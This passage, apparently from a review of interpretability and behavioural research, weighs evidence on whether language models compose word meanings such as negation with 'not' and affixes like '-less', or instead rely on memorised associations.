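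This is a stricter requirement than another property that researchers also call compositional. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures how close the effects of separate features on a model's behaviour come to adding up. They never added up exactly in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but in many cases a sum accounted for most of the effect. The sum worked better for copying text and making verbs agree with their subjects than for recalling facts. Adding up fixed effects can't be enough for negation, as the earlier example of "frog" and "dog" showed.

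There is fairly good evidence that models use a shared operation for the separate word "not". Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. both found that "not" moves vectors in a similar direction for many bases, and Nguyen et al. could add or remove negation in sentences with new verbs. However, removing the shared direction had little effect in Llama, so the operation may not take the same form in every model.

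The evidence is weaker for affixes. Xia and Kalita's matrices worked on word pairs that weren't used to build them, but the words were familiar to the models, and predicting the first token may require only copying the base. Models also applied real drug-name endings to invented stems, but those endings identify a type of drug on their own.

Preserving the meaning of the negated word is harder, and the findings on "not" are mixed. The middle layers of Llama promoted suitable words, such as "solid" for "not gas", but the model might only have been retrieving a familiar opposite. The models that Yoon and colleagues tested often defaulted to the same answer even when the question ruled it out, perhaps because they had partly lost the information about what to avoid.

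The clearest causal evidence that a model applies an operation to a separate base comes from requests for opposites. Lindsey and colleagues changed the word and the request separately inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. This result meets the first two requirements better than any result on negation, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates when a model reads "unhappy".

Almost no one has tested how models adjust meaning to context. Ross and colleagues used stories about fake crowds to show that models can change their answers to suit a situation, but they didn't examine the processing behind those answers. An experiment on "-less" would keep the word the same and vary what it describes, as in "a hopeless person" and "a hopeless situation". A mechanism that gave the same result for both would capture only part of what the suffix does.

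### The case for stored associations

A model trained on text containing "hopeless" many thousands of times gains little by working out the word's meaning from "hope" and "-less" each time. Storing the meaning of the whole word also gives better results for irregular words, since a model that relied on the parts of "priceless" would interpret it as "worthless". Mo and colleagues found an error of this kind with drug names, and a weak tendency for OLMo to rely more on the whole name when it was common. Ross and colleagues note that people also store common expressions, including phrases whose meanings they could easily work out.

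Learned associations explain many errors better than composition does. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" seems to have relied on the association between Spain and Madrid and made too little use of "not". Similarly, a model that is sure a homemade cat is a cat seems to have relied on the usual pattern, in which "homemade" doesn't change what kind of thing the noun describes.

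A system that succeeds on new examples may still rely on associations, because it may generalise without having a compositional structure. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) cites earlier work on languages that emerge in computer models, which found no correlation between how compositional a language was and how well the system generalised. However, the thesis also argues that the usual measures of compositionality detect regularity rather than composition, which weakens this evidence.

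The idea that models rely on memorised meanings is hardest to defend for "not", which can apply to almost any phrase. No model could have memorised a separate meaning for each negated phrase, and a shared direction would be surprising if it had. Associations may still determine the final answer, but models must process "not" itself in a more general way. Models could have memorised familiar words with affixes, however, because there are few enough of them, and no published experiment on "hopeless" or "unhappy" appears to rule this out.

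New words such as "printerless" are an intermediate case. A model could interpret "printerless" by its similarity to "paperless" and "wireless", which Ross and colleagues would call analogy because it uses information about other expressions. But a neural network learns everything it knows about "-less" from other expressions, and it doesn't need to look them up again to interpret a new one. If training on thousands of such words has produced a single operation that works for any base, the model composes meanings, even though it learned to do so from examples. Analogy and composition can be distinguished only where similar expressions suggest the wrong meaning, as other homemade things do for "homemade money".
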